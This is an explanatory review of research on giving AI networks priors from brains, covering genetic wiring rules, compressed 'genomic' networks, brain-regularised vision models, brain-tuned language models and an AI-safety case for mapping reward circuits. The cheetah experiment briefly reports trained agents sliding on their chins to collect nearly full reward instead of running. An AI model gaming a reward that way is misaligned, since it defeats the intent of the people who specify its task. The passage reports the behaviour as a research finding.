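Genes seem to be enough to set the main cell classes, the layers, the rough placing of areas and most long-distance projections. They also set conditions for learning, such as which synapses can change and for how long. Neural activity determines much of the rest, including which of many similar neurons connect. This supports the view that the fine wiring of an adult cortex depends largely on the individual animal's history.

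Retinal waves are a part of the prior that no wiring map contains. They are simple training data that the brain makes for itself, and a program that generates similar data could be very short. An engineer could train a network on artificial waves before showing it real images. This would probably not help a network that will later see a billion photographs, but it might help one that has to learn from few.

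The largest uncertainty is whether neural activity is instructive or only permissive. If it is permissive, neurons need to fire to mature, but the pattern of firing doesn't matter and an engineer can ignore it. If it is instructive, the pattern carries information that ends up in the wiring. Blurred vision does more harm to a ferret than darkness, which suggests that patterns matter after the eyes open. The evidence for the period before that is more mixed. Barabási and colleagues cite experiments in which axons still chose the right targets when spikes were blocked across large regions of cortex, while Gorzek and Trachtenberg write that all aspects of visual cortical development "appear to be activity dependent".

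Zebrafish larvae have no six-layered cortex, so their success after four days without neural activity doesn't show whether the mammalian cortex can wire itself without that activity. Nobody has repeated the experiment in mice, because a newborn mouse with no neural activity would stop breathing. Silencing only the cortex, from before birth until after the eyes open, would avoid that problem.

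## Could engineers copy the growth program instead of the finished wiring?

An engineer could copy the chemical labels that help neurons find their partners, and the rules for matching those labels, instead of copying each connection in a brain.

### A thousand neurons with three-bit labels

Recording which connections exist among 1,000 neurons takes 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, bits if any neuron may connect to any other or to itself. If the connections depend only on which of eight labels each neuron has, it is enough to record the labels and a table with one entry for every ordered pair of labels. An entry is 1 if neurons with the first label connect to neurons with the second, and 0 if they don't. Each label takes three bits, so the labels take 3,000 bits and the table takes 8 × 8, or 64, for a total of 3,064 bits.

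The rule can be written as a product of matrices. Let $X$ have a row for each neuron and a column for each label, with a 1 in the column of the neuron's own label and 0 elsewhere. If $O$ is the table, the wiring is

$$W = X\,O\,X^{T}.$$

For example, suppose neurons 1 and 2 have label A, neurons 3 and 4 have label B, and the only rule is that A connects to B:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

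Neurons 1 and 2 each connect to both 3 and 4. No table could connect neuron 1 only to 3 and neuron 2 only to 4, because neurons with the same label have identical rows in $X$ and therefore the same partners. The rule also can't produce like-to-like wiring among cortical neurons of one type unless the label includes what each neuron responds to. If every neuron needs its own label, the table again has a million entries and saves nothing.

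With 125 neurons per label, each 1 in the table connects every neuron in one group to every neuron in another, forming a block of 125 × 125 connections that network scientists call a biclique. *A Genetic Model of the Connectome* (Barabási and Barabási, 2020) found more large bicliques in the connectomes of three species than chance would produce, and the neurons in many of them also had similar gene expression. Real wiring therefore shows some signs of label-based rules.

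Nearly all of the 3,064 bits encode the labels. For the human brain, three-bit labels alone would need fifty times the genome's capacity, so the genome can't store the labels either. Growth has to produce them, for instance from a cell's position or ancestry, and a copied program would have to do the same.

### Inferring rules from the worm

If researchers know both the wiring $W$ and the genes active in each neuron, $X$, they can solve the equation for $O$, the unknown rules. The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious animal to try this on. According to *Using Expression Profiles of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons To Identify Genes*, most of its neurons connect to only about half of the neurons they touch, and that half is much the same in every worm. The rules have to explain why a neuron connects to some of the neurons it touches and not to others.

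Kovács, Barabási and Barabási (2020), in *Uncovering the genetic blueprint of the C. elegans nervous system*, started with gap junctions, the channels that join two neurons directly. Worms build them from 25 proteins called innexins, which gives 25 × 26 / 2 = 325 possible pairs of innexins to test. The worm's 302 neurons form about 45,000 pairs, although only neurons in contact can have a gap junction. The team's method accounted for contact and data errors, and picked out 19 interactions between innexins. Earlier experiments had supported five of them, and the other 14 are predictions that laboratories can test.

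Synapses are harder because many more genes might matter. If a thousand genes could influence which neurons form synapses, there would be a million ordered pairs of genes to consider. The worm has only 118 anatomically distinct classes of neuron, and neurons of one class have similar gene activity, so the wiring provides about $118^2$, or 14,000, independent data points. Many different sets of rules would fit them equally well. *Molecular topography of an entire nervous system* (2021) has since measured gene activity in all the worm's neuron types, which makes $X$ more accurate but doesn't add any classes.

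Even for gap junctions, the rules for which neurons connect describe only part of the result. *Gap junction innexin asymmetry in C. elegans suggests a diode blocking mechanism* (2026) reports that some coupled worm neurons express different innexins, so current may flow through their junction more easily in one direction than the other.

### Networks built from gene gradients

Barabási and Beynon (2021), in *Complex Computation from Developmental Priors*, asked whether such rules are expressive enough to build a useful network. They generated an artificial network's weights from $X O X^T$, using real numbers instead of zeros and ones. Backpropagation changed only the gene expression and the rules, which then generated new weights at each step. They meant this training to model evolution, so the generated network's score represents its ability at birth.

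They first built a network that classifies handwritten digits with a single layer of 7,840 weights. Trained normally, it gets 93% right. With one gene, the generated network got nearly 25%, with five it got over 80%, and with nine it matched the normal one. But the nine-gene version needed about 90% as many parameters as the original, because each of the 784 input neurons needed its own expression level for every gene. Ten genes can reproduce any table of weights with ten columns (one per digit), so the match at nine is weak evidence about biology.

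The saving became large when they stopped storing the labels. They placed the neurons on a 28-by-28 grid and gave each gene a centre, from which its expression faded with distance, much as a morphogen does in the embryo. A gene then needs only three numbers per layer, two for the position of its centre and one for its spread. With $G$ genes and $L$ layers, the whole description takes

$$P = G^2 + 3GL$$

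numbers, however many neurons there are. For a two-layer network with about 622,000 weights, roughly 160 numbers were enough for over 80% accuracy, and about 620 for over 90%.

Barabási and Beynon also explain how gene gradients can produce the local receptive fields of a convolutional network. If four genes are each concentrated in a different corner of a sheet of cells, a neuron that accepts input only from cells expressing the top-left gene has its receptive field in that corner. A neuron that accepts input only from cells expressing both the top-left and top-right genes has its receptive field in the top middle, where the two genes overlap. A handful of such rules can cover the sheet with small receptive fields without the genome having to list the cells in each one.

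In the peer-reviewed version, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) compared the gene gradients with a "random basis", which builds weights by combining fixed random patterns and training only the combinations. The two methods reached the same accuracy with the same number of adjustable values on the two-layer network, though gradients did better on the single-layer network when there were very few values to adjust. Most of the compression therefore reflects how few numbers it takes to recognise handwritten digits. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a harder test, a small convolutional network generated from gradients scored 52.5%, compared with 50.6% for an ordinary one with the same number of parameters.

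### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

Shuvaev and colleagues replaced the table of rules with a small neural network, which they call the genomic network. It takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Each neuron in the large network has a unique label, usually a short string of binary digits. Ten digits can distinguish 1,024 neurons and twenty can distinguish about a million, so the genomic network barely has to grow as the large one does. The labels don't need to be stored, because a program can generate them by counting. For neurons that receive pixels, the digits encode the pixel's row and column, which gives the genomic network some information about position from the start.

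The algorithm repeats the following steps, 500 times in the image experiments:

1. Train the large network on its task for a while.
2. Train the genomic network to predict the large network's weights from the labels.
3. Generate a complete new set of weights from the genomic network and use them as the large network's next starting point.

The genomic network is too small to store every weight, so it can only retain regularities. Over many rounds, the large network settles on a solution that the small one can encode. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that real evolution works differently, because in their method what the large network learns in one generation feeds directly into the genome of the next.

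| Task | Weights and biases in the large network | Compression | Score before any further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider (video game) | About 3.3 million | 492-fold | Nearly that of the trained network | |
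| HalfCheetah (simulated running) | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to that of the trained network | |

Both image networks would score 10% with random weights. In BeamRider, the untrained network still played very well at about 3,500-fold compression.

These ratios depend on how oversized the large network was. The digit network that was compressed 322-fold is generated from 1,973 numbers and scores 94%. The single-layer network that Barabási and Beynon started from has 7,840 weights and scores 93%, so the compression relative to that network is only about fourfold. The human cortex would need far more compression than any of these networks, and nobody knows how much of its wiring is similarly redundant.

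Compression gave the networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. On CIFAR-10, a compressed network started at a higher score, then improved along the same curve as a randomly initialised network that had already reached that score. This is disappointing for anyone who wants a prior mainly to save data on new tasks, so the tests on new tasks matter more.

In the first of these, starting from a genomic network trained on handwritten digits made learning on pictures of clothing in the same format slightly slower than starting from random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that digits are too simple to require general knowledge of images. Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked better. Ordinary transfer, which copies all the trained weights, cut the training needed from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the genomic network did equally well with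 1/92 as many numbers. When they transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes with the compressed weights and 4.8 with the uncompressed ones. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting from scratch, because those layers are specific to the old task.

The simulated cheetah provides the best evidence that compression can improve a solution. Uncompressed networks often learned to slide along on their chins or backs, which earned nearly as much reward as running. The compressed networks ran normally. When the team made gravity 50% stronger, both kinds did badly at first. The compressed networks recovered within several hundred attempts, but the uncompressed ones took much longer because they had to unlearn the sliding. But the learning curves come from only four training runs, and the network was small and barely compressed.

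This work also left the learning rules unchanged. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest optimising them together with the wiring, which would bring the method closer to what a real genome specifies.

### A language model that inherits its wiring

In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) tested inherited structure in language models. They trained a standard model with 124 million weights on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They then deleted the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the others to the same small size while keeping their signs, and trained the model again. After six generations of this, about a quarter of the weights remained. The result, which they call a "model connectome", records only which connections exist and whether each starts out positive or negative.

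They gave this connectome to a fresh model and trained it on a small collection of 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child hears by the age of ten. The model predicted new text better than an ordinary model with all 124 million weights, trained on the same collection, and scored higher on tests of common sense and general knowledge. A model with an equally sparse random connectome did worse than both, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the gain. A larger model, pruned from 417 million weights to 109 million and trained on the small collection, did about as well as the 124-million-weight model trained on the large one.

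Unlike Shuvaev's, this prior made learning faster without giving the model much ability at the start. But the speedup applies only to the final model. Building the connectome took six rounds of 7,000 training steps, compared with 2,000 steps to use it, and both used text from the same collection. Kotar and Tuckute didn't test whether the wiring helps with anything besides language.

Stored at about one bit per possible connection, the connectome takes up 16 megabytes for 124 million weights, so a version for the human brain would be far too large to fit in the genome. The experiment is good evidence that the layout and signs of connections can provide a useful prior without their exact strengths, but it doesn't produce a compact rule for generating that layout.

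### Selecting for the ability to learn

Unlike animals, Kotar and Tuckute's connectome and Shuvaev's genomic network inherit what earlier generations learned. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, kept learning separate from inheritance. In each generation, they trained every network in a population for a while, then scored it. The best networks' offspring inherited the weights their parents had *before* learning, with small random changes. Selection therefore favours networks that learn well, whether or not they can do the task at birth. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect.

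In the simplest test, the network had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved network managed about five steps, no better than an untrained one. Its choices were consistent, though, and overlapped with those of successful networks more than expected by chance. The second task was to learn facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly. The evolved networks again performed badly before training, but they learned faster. After 4,000 generations, a network needed only 148 passes through the data to master the task, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved.

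The journal eLife, which publishes an editorial assessment with each paper, called this one "useful" but its evidence "incomplete". One reviewer asked for a control that repeatedly trains a single network briefly and then adds random noise, to test whether selection contributes anything. The same reviewer thought it implausible that a genome would transmit every weight, and wanted the networks to evolve on many tasks before facing a new one. The second reviewer wrote that the method is close enough to existing ones to be a rediscovery. Hinton and Nowlan simulated inherited starting points in 1987, and MAML, a technique introduced in 2017, searches for starting weights that let a network learn quickly. The second reviewer also suspected that the results depend heavily on settings such as how long each network learns per generation. Midler and Vazquez had not yet revised the paper.

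The request for many tasks seems the most important. Evolution used 40 million training passes (100 networks, each trained for 100 passes, in each of 4,000 generations) to save about 1,450 passes on the same task. That is worthwhile only if the evolved network also learns other tasks faster. *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (Tonelli and Mouret, 2013) had earlier reported signs that evolving a compact growth rule, instead of each connection separately, makes networks better learners, but on a simple conditioning task.

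### Searching for a program that grows a mouse brain

None of these networks got its wiring from an animal. A more direct approach is to look for a growth program whose output matches a measured brain. One tool for this is the neural cellular automaton, a grid of simulated cells that all run the same small neural network. Each cell repeatedly updates its state based on its neighbours' states, and researchers train the network until the grid grows into a chosen pattern. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* describes how Google researcher Alexander Mordvintsev used this method to grow butterfly patterns that can replace a damaged wing.

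In 2026, researchers applied this method to the mouse. They trained a neural cellular automaton to reproduce data from axon-tracing experiments, then compared the states of its cells with the genes active at the same places in a mouse brain. The automaton outperformed a simple linear model with no growth, but only when it was small. The researchers take this as a sign that compact programs are closer to the biology. It could also mean that reusing a few rules makes good use of a small number of parameters, whatever real brains do. Axon tracing shows which parts of the brain send axons where, not which cells connect, so a program that fits these data may still get the local circuits wrong.

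Engineers could also model the finished wiring and skip growth, as Jain and Lichtman proposed. *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) fits a generative model to mouse visual cortex wiring from MICrONS and to fly wiring from FlyWire, to look for a few numbers that capture the main features of each. An engineer could vary these numbers to produce new cortex-like networks, without claiming that any genome works that way.

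### Many programs can grow the same wiring

A program that reproduces a brain's wiring need not be the one the animal uses. This is easy to see in the label model. Take any invertible matrix $A$ and replace the labels $X$ with $XA$ and the rules $O$ with $A^{-1}O(A^{-1})^{T}$. Then

$$(XA)\,\big(A^{-1}O(A^{-1})^{T}\big)\,(XA)^{T} = X\,O\,X^{T},$$

so the wiring is identical. Wiring alone therefore can't reveal the rules, and Kovács and colleagues needed gene expression to fix $X$. Growth over time adds further possibilities. *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome* (2014) notes that biologists have described several mechanisms that could divide a network into densely connected modules. In one of them, neurons that form synapses during the same period of development end up in the same module.

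An engineer who only wants the mouse's wiring can use any program that produces it, but the choice of program matters when the engineer wants a bigger network. Suppose each neuron in a ring of 1,000 connects to the five nearest on either side. One program might connect each neuron to five neighbours on each side, and another to every neuron within 0.5% of the ring's length. Both produce the same wiring at 1,000 neurons, but at 10,000 the first still gives each neuron ten partners, while the second gives it a hundred. Maps of related animals with different brain sizes would distinguish these two programs, and maps of one species at different ages would rule out others. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) describes a format that could use maps from different ages. A small evolved network takes the neurons' positions and the animal's age and generates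 the wiring for that age. So far, this network has been evolved to control simulated behaviour, not to match real maps.

### What is missing is a program taken from a brain

The networks that performed well on tasks got their priors from training on those tasks or similar ones, which is the search that copying a brain was supposed to avoid. These experiments do show that a short description can hold a useful prior, which is necessary for copying the one that evolution produced. The worm and mouse studies start from brains, but they judge a set of rules by how well it accounts for the wiring. A stronger test would be to grow a network from rules inferred from an animal, train it on new tasks, and compare it with one grown from the same rules with the labels shuffled. The fly is the best candidate because its maps already assign nearly every neuron to a type.

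Reading the program directly from DNA is much further off. Barabási and colleagues say their model applies only after neurons have specialised, migrated and sent their axons to roughly the right place, by which point most of growth has already happened. In the worm, researchers have found many genes that guide axons or help to build synapses. But *Gene Expression of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons Carries Information on Their Synaptic Connectivity* notes that mutations that change which partner a neuron connects to have been difficult to find, mainly because this step comes so late in a long chain of events. A mutation that disrupts an earlier step changes everything after it.

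The label model also leaves out the competition between axons that positions them in the visual system, and the spontaneous firing that sharpens their map. A program that included those would have to simulate the neurons' activity while it grew the network. That would still take far less computation than rerunning evolution, but an engineer would need to know which parts of development to simulate and which to replace with a shortcut.

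## Can an AI model inherit brain structure from recordings of neural activity?

Researchers cannot yet grow a useful network from rules inferred from an animal, but they can record thousands of its neurons while it looks at pictures. Several teams have trained artificial networks to respond as those neurons do, hoping the networks would inherit some of the animal's evolved brain structure.

Most experiments of this kind have tried to make networks more robust to changes that people barely notice, such as a little noise in a photograph or the tiny alterations in an adversarial image. The best defence so far is adversarial training, which adds such altered images to the training data but takes a lot of computation. Mineault and colleagues point out that the most robust networks for the CIFAR pictures took about as much computation to train as the language model GPT-3.5, and still do worse than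 people. Brains evidently become robust with less computation.

### A penalty for responding unlike a brain

The usual method adds a second goal to ordinary training. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, trained a convolutional network to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{similarity}}.$$

The first term measures how badly the network classifies pictures. The second is a penalty that grows as the network's internal responses become less like those of a mouse, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight. Engineers call this kind of penalty a regulariser because it steers training towards some solutions and away from others.

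A unit in the network has no counterpart among the mouse's neurons, so Li and colleagues compared how the two systems group pictures. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the responses to picture $i$ and picture $j$, on a scale from −1 to 1. The penalty for that pair is

$$L_{\text{similarity}} = \left[\operatorname{arctanh}\!\big(S_{ij}^{\text{network}}\big) - \operatorname{arctanh}\!\big(S_{ij}^{\text{mouse}}\big)\right]^2,$$

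where arctanh stretches the ends of the scale so that differences near −1 and 1 count for more. Suppose two photographs produce rather different activity in the mouse, with a similarity of 0.2, but nearly the same activity in the network, with a similarity of 0.8. The penalty is $(1.10 - 0.20)^2 \approx 0.80$. If training brings the network's similarity down to 0.3, the penalty falls to about 0.01. Training alternates between labelled pictures, which supply the first term, and pairs of pictures that the mice saw, which supply the second.

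Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, gave the network a second task instead. It had to classify pictures and also predict, from one of its middle layers, how strongly each recorded neuron would fire. Their loss was

$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}L_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}L_{\text{neural}} + \log\sigma_c + \log\sigma_n.$$

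Training adjusts $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_n$ along with the network's weights, so it sets the balance that Li and colleagues set by hand with $\alpha$. A large $\sigma_n$ discounts errors in predicting the neurons, but it also raises the last term, so those errors still affect training. Li and colleagues had considered predicting neurons directly but decided against it, arguing that the step that converts the network's responses into predictions could hide large differences in how the network represents pictures.

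### Mice, then monkeys

Li and colleagues showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex. The mice saw most of the photographs only once, and a neuron's response to the same photograph varies a lot between viewings. So the team trained a small network to predict the neurons' responses, then used its predictions in place of the recordings.

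The main network classified greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. With the strongest noise added, it got about 50% right, compared with about 20% for the same network without the penalty. The penalty reduced accuracy on clean pictures only slightly. Using the raw recordings without the predictive step did not give the same improvement.

To test the network against adversarial attacks, the team searched for the smallest change to each picture that made it give a wrong answer. The table gives the typical size of that change, measured first by the largest change to any one pixel and then by the overall change to the picture. Higher numbers mean a more robust network.

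| What the penalty pulled the network towards | Largest change to a pixel | Overall change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| A layer of another artificial network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Real mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The real data gave the largest gain in both columns, but shuffled data gave about half of it, so about half of the benefit came from having a penalty of this form at all. The gain was also small. On the first measure, the mouse-regularised network scored 0.0034, while an adversarially trained network reached 0.029, more than eight times as much. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0034 is less than one of the 256 levels that screens usually show. Li and colleagues reply that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kind of attack it trains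 on, whereas their penalty helped against several kinds.

Safarani and colleagues recorded far fewer neurons, 458 in the primary visual cortex of two macaques, but showed the monkeys about 24,000 photographs. They tested the network on 14 kinds of distortion absent from its training. It did better than an ordinary network on nine, mostly kinds of noise, blur and digital distortion, but no better on weather effects. Shuffling the monkeys' responses between pictures removed the benefit completely, a clearer result than the one in mice.

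They also trained a comparison network whose early layers were trained on those same distortions, and the monkey-trained network often performed nearly as well. But an engineer who knows which distortions to expect can simply add distorted pictures to the training data, without monkey recordings. The recordings would be most useful against distortions that nobody anticipated.

In 2022, Dapello and colleagues, who had earlier built VOneNet with its fixed model of visual cortex, moved on to the inferior temporal cortex, a higher area that monkeys use to recognise objects. According to Mineault and colleagues, recordings from only 188 neurons and 2,880 pictures raised accuracy under a weak attack by 20.9 points over an undefended network on pictures of the same kind. Under a slightly stronger attack on a different collection of photographs, the gain was 11.1 points. These gains are a long way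 from a real defence, since the first attack could change each pixel by at most a quarter of one brightness level. Mineault and colleagues give no figure for shuffled recordings in their summary.

### The same gain without a mouse

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, asked what the mouse data contributed to Li and colleagues' result. They compared the mouse similarities with a much cruder measure, the similarity between the pixels of the two pictures. The two measures had a correlation of 0.83, so pixel similarity accounts for about 69% of the variation in the mouse similarities.

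They then kept Li and colleagues' penalty but replaced the mouse data with a rule. The network should respond in the same way to two pictures if their pixel similarity is above 0.8, in opposite ways if it is below −0.8, and in unrelated ways otherwise. Networks trained with this rule withstood noise and two kinds of attack about as well as those trained on mouse data. Neither method helped against a third kind of attack. Pixel similarity without the cut-offs worked less well, and failed against one of the attacks that the rule resisted.

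The result also weakens one reason to think that the mice inherited the pattern of similarities. Li and colleagues found that the pattern was nearly the same in different mice, but every mouse saw the same photographs, and much of the pattern was already in the photographs.

Attias and colleagues found the rule by studying a penalty based on mouse neurons. As with the fly's smell-tagging trick, a short principle could replace the biological data, but their test covers only the mouse experiment. Safarani and colleagues checked a similar explanation for their monkey network, that it had learned to ignore fine detail, where noise is strongest, and found that this could explain only part of the effect. Their network also put more weight on the borders of objects and on the parts of a picture that draw people's attention.

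Mineault and colleagues ran simulations to see how much this method could achieve at best. An adversarially trained network stood in for the brain, which let them produce unlimited recordings without noise. A second network then learned a simple classification task. On the smallest training set, it classified 45% of attacked examples correctly when it learned only from the first network's answers, 62% when it also had to match that network's internal responses, and 68% with adversarial training instead. Combining matching with adversarial training added at most one percentage point to adversarial training alone. As they added noise to the internal responses in a similar test on CIFAR-10, the benefit of matching them shrank and eventually disappeared.

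They conclude that recordings offer "a rather narrow direct path" to robust networks, but still hope that understanding the brain's method will lead to better algorithms. They also criticise the field for comparing its networks with undefended ones, when an engineer would want a comparison with the best defences.

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) suggests that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as the corresponding neurons. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine such networks with recordings from two higher visual areas of macaques, and found them no closer to the monkeys than ordinary networks were. Safarani and colleagues had found that their networks became more robust as they predicted the neurons better, but evidently networks can also become robust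 without becoming more like brains.

### A general model of mouse visual cortex

The mouse experiment worked only with a model that could predict the neurons' responses, so a better model might be a better source to copy from. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a much stronger one. It has four parts:

1. The first uses the position of the mouse's eyes to work out what the mouse actually saw of a video.
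2. The second tracks running and pupil size, which affect how strongly neurons respond.
3. The third and largest, the core, turns the video into a set of visual features.
4. The last gives each neuron a place in the visual field and a list of weights, and predicts the neuron's activity by adding up the core's features at that place according to the weights.

The team trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For each new mouse, they kept this core fixed and fitted only the other three parts. They scored the model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, adjusted for the neurons' variability so that a perfect model would score 1. With the shared core, the typical score on new videos passed 0.65 in every mouse after less than 30 minutes of recording. Models trained only on the new mouse needed more than an hour of recording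 to match this.

The model also predicted responses to kinds of image missing from its training, including moving dots, flashing spots and still photographs. For small patches of drifting stripes, it scored 0.55 with 16 minutes of natural-video data from the new mouse. Individual models again needed more than an hour of data.

Each neuron's weights are a compact description of what it responds to. Using data from the mouse in the MICrONS map, Wang and colleagues showed that the model could distinguish types of excitatory neuron that anatomists had defined by other means. Other teams used the model to predict the shape of dendrites, and Ding and colleagues used it to predict which neurons connect. So recordings contain some information about structure, though they show only statistical tendencies in which neurons connect.

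The core is a better candidate for a prior than any one animal's responses, because eight mice share it and the particulars of each mouse end up mostly in the parts that the team fits separately for each animal. But Wang and colleagues tested the core by predicting mouse neurons, which doesn't show whether it would help a network learn another task from less data. The mice also all grew up in laboratories, so what they share includes a good deal of similar experience.

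### How many hours of recording

Mineault and colleagues estimated how much data such models need by combining ten studies of visual areas in mice and macaques. If $t$ is the recording time and $F$ is the share of a neuron's predictable variation that a model explains, the results fit

$$F = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\log t + c)}},$$

an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time, where $a$ and $c$ are constants for each area. To reach an $F$ of 80%, they project 3 hours of recording in the primary visual cortex of macaques, 8 hours in that of mice, and 26 hours in V4, a higher visual area of macaques. One session with electrodes lasts at most three or four hours. They call these best-case figures, since the studies mostly tested models on the same kind of picture that they had trained on.

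Those hours are for fitting individual neurons. Copying the brain's way of seeing requires the core, which takes far more data. Using data from one mouse study, Mineault and colleagues estimated $a$ at 1.13 for fitting a neuron's weights and 0.15 for the core. An improvement that takes twice as much data for the weights would therefore take $2^{1.13/0.15}$, or about 185, times as much for the core. But data for the core can come from different neurons, sessions and animals, which is why Wang and colleagues' pooled recordings were so effective.

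Recording technology is improving quickly enough to help. Mineault and colleagues found that the number of neurons researchers can image at once has doubled about every 1.6 years, and they expect recordings of ten million neurons by 2035. The number researchers can record with electrodes has doubled only every 5.2 years.

### Tuning language models on brain scans

Electrodes in people are rare, so work on language mostly uses functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow. Each point in a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) describes further training speech models on scans of people listening to stories. After this training, two of the three families of models were better at predicting new recordings from the brain's language regions. According to Mineault and colleagues, the tuned models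 also did better at tasks that require understanding, such as recognising speech and identifying types of sentence, and relied less on low-level features of sound.

In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026), an essay for The Transmitter, Mariya Toneva reviews her laboratory's progress on brain-tuning. She reports that the tuned models can predict brain activity for new people and new stories, which makes it unlikely that they only memorise one listener's habits. But tuning a large model takes more brain data than any one study usually provides, and her team is still looking for ways to combine smaller datasets from different people. Her aim is to learn about the brain from the models rather than to build better AI.

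Toneva also warns against trusting "brain scores", which measure how well a model predicts brain activity. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in regions that process speech sounds. Her team traced this to word length, since longer written words usually have more sounds. When they removed information about word length from the model, it could no longer predict activity in those regions. A penalty for failing to match the brain could favor the same kind of coincidence.

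Mineault and colleagues think that tuning language models would take at least tens of hours of recording from each person, and ideally hundreds. One existing project scanned people while they watched about 50 hours of the television series *Friends*. They also ask when brain data would be worth the trouble, given that behaviour is so much cheaper to record. The best text-decoding result they list for functional MRI extracted about 7 bits per second. At that rate,

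$$100\ \text{hours} \times 3600\ \text{s/hour} \times 7\ \text{bits/s} \approx 2.5\ \text{million bits},$$

or about 0.3 megabytes. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, so a microphone would collect more than five times as much from the same person in the same time. Decoding rates measure what a scan reveals about words or pictures and not everything that a model might learn from it, but the gap is large.

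Mineault and colleagues see two cases where brain data could still be more useful than behavioural data. The first is if recording methods improve, and implanted electrodes have already reached about 13 bits per second. The second is if brain data shows something that behaviour doesn't, such as how a person reached a decision. An early study of the second case tuned language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit, though Mineault and colleagues suspect that it had too little data.

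### Inherited or learned?

Recordings, like maps of adult wiring, reflect both inherited and learned structure. The monkeys in Safarani and colleagues' experiment had years of visual experience, and the people scanned in the speech experiments had spent decades learning their language. Most of what transfers from the speech recordings is probably learned, since people don't inherit the meanings of English words.

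The inherited share of the signal could be larger in early visual areas, because young mice already have selective responses when their eyes first open. An experimenter could test this by training one network on recordings from mice at that age and another on recordings from adults. If the two networks were equally robust, the useful part of the signal would have been present before the mice had seen much. If only the adult recordings helped, the useful part would have come from visual experience.

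Shakiba and colleagues gave recurrent networks starting weights based on activity in the MICrONS mouse and found that some of the benefit doesn't depend on matching particular neurons. The weights also kept the networks trainable when every recurrent connection had to be excitatory. Under that restriction, networks with random starting weights stayed near chance on all three tasks, while those with weights derived from the mouse mostly did well. The pattern in the weights that is responsible might fit in a short description, as the pixel rule did.

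The vision experiments also mostly didn't test for the main benefit of a prior, which is learning new tasks from fewer examples. They tested how well a network coped with noise, distortion and attacks on a task it had already learned. Li and colleagues mention preliminary gains in learning from few examples and in transferring to new kinds of images, but give no figures.

Behavioural data provide better evidence on that point. Mineault and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which two pictures in each set of three were most alike. Researchers trained a model on those judgements, used it to label a large number of photographs, and tuned existing vision models on the labels. The tuned models learned better from few examples and coped better with unfamiliar pictures. The judgements also came from adults, but researchers can collect them through a website, without surgery.

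## Would brain maps help more with AI's goals or with its abilities?

Inherited brain structure affects both how an animal learns and what it wants. Most attempts to copy it have aimed to improve AI's abilities, such as recognising pictures more reliably. Some AI safety researchers think that helping with AI's goals is the better reason to map brains.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, a number calculated by code called the reward function. Byrnes, the physicist turned AI safety researcher who divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems, gives an example in *We need a field of reward function design*. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing them, would learn to win at Othello if it received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swapped the two numbers, it would become equally good at losing. Byrnes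 complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what to reward, while the rest covers how to get more reward.

### Byrnes's argument for mapping

Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to work roughly as he thinks the brain does, with steering signals training a general learner. If researchers understand the learner first, he argues, they will be able to build powerful systems without knowing how to make them care about anyone. So he wants them to understand the steering circuits, especially those behind human social instincts, before the learner, ideally long before.

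He thinks neuroscience is heading for the opposite order. Nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They ask how reward signals change the brain, but hardly anyone asks how the brain calculates those signals. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the circuits that calculate reward signals, because it is so uniform.

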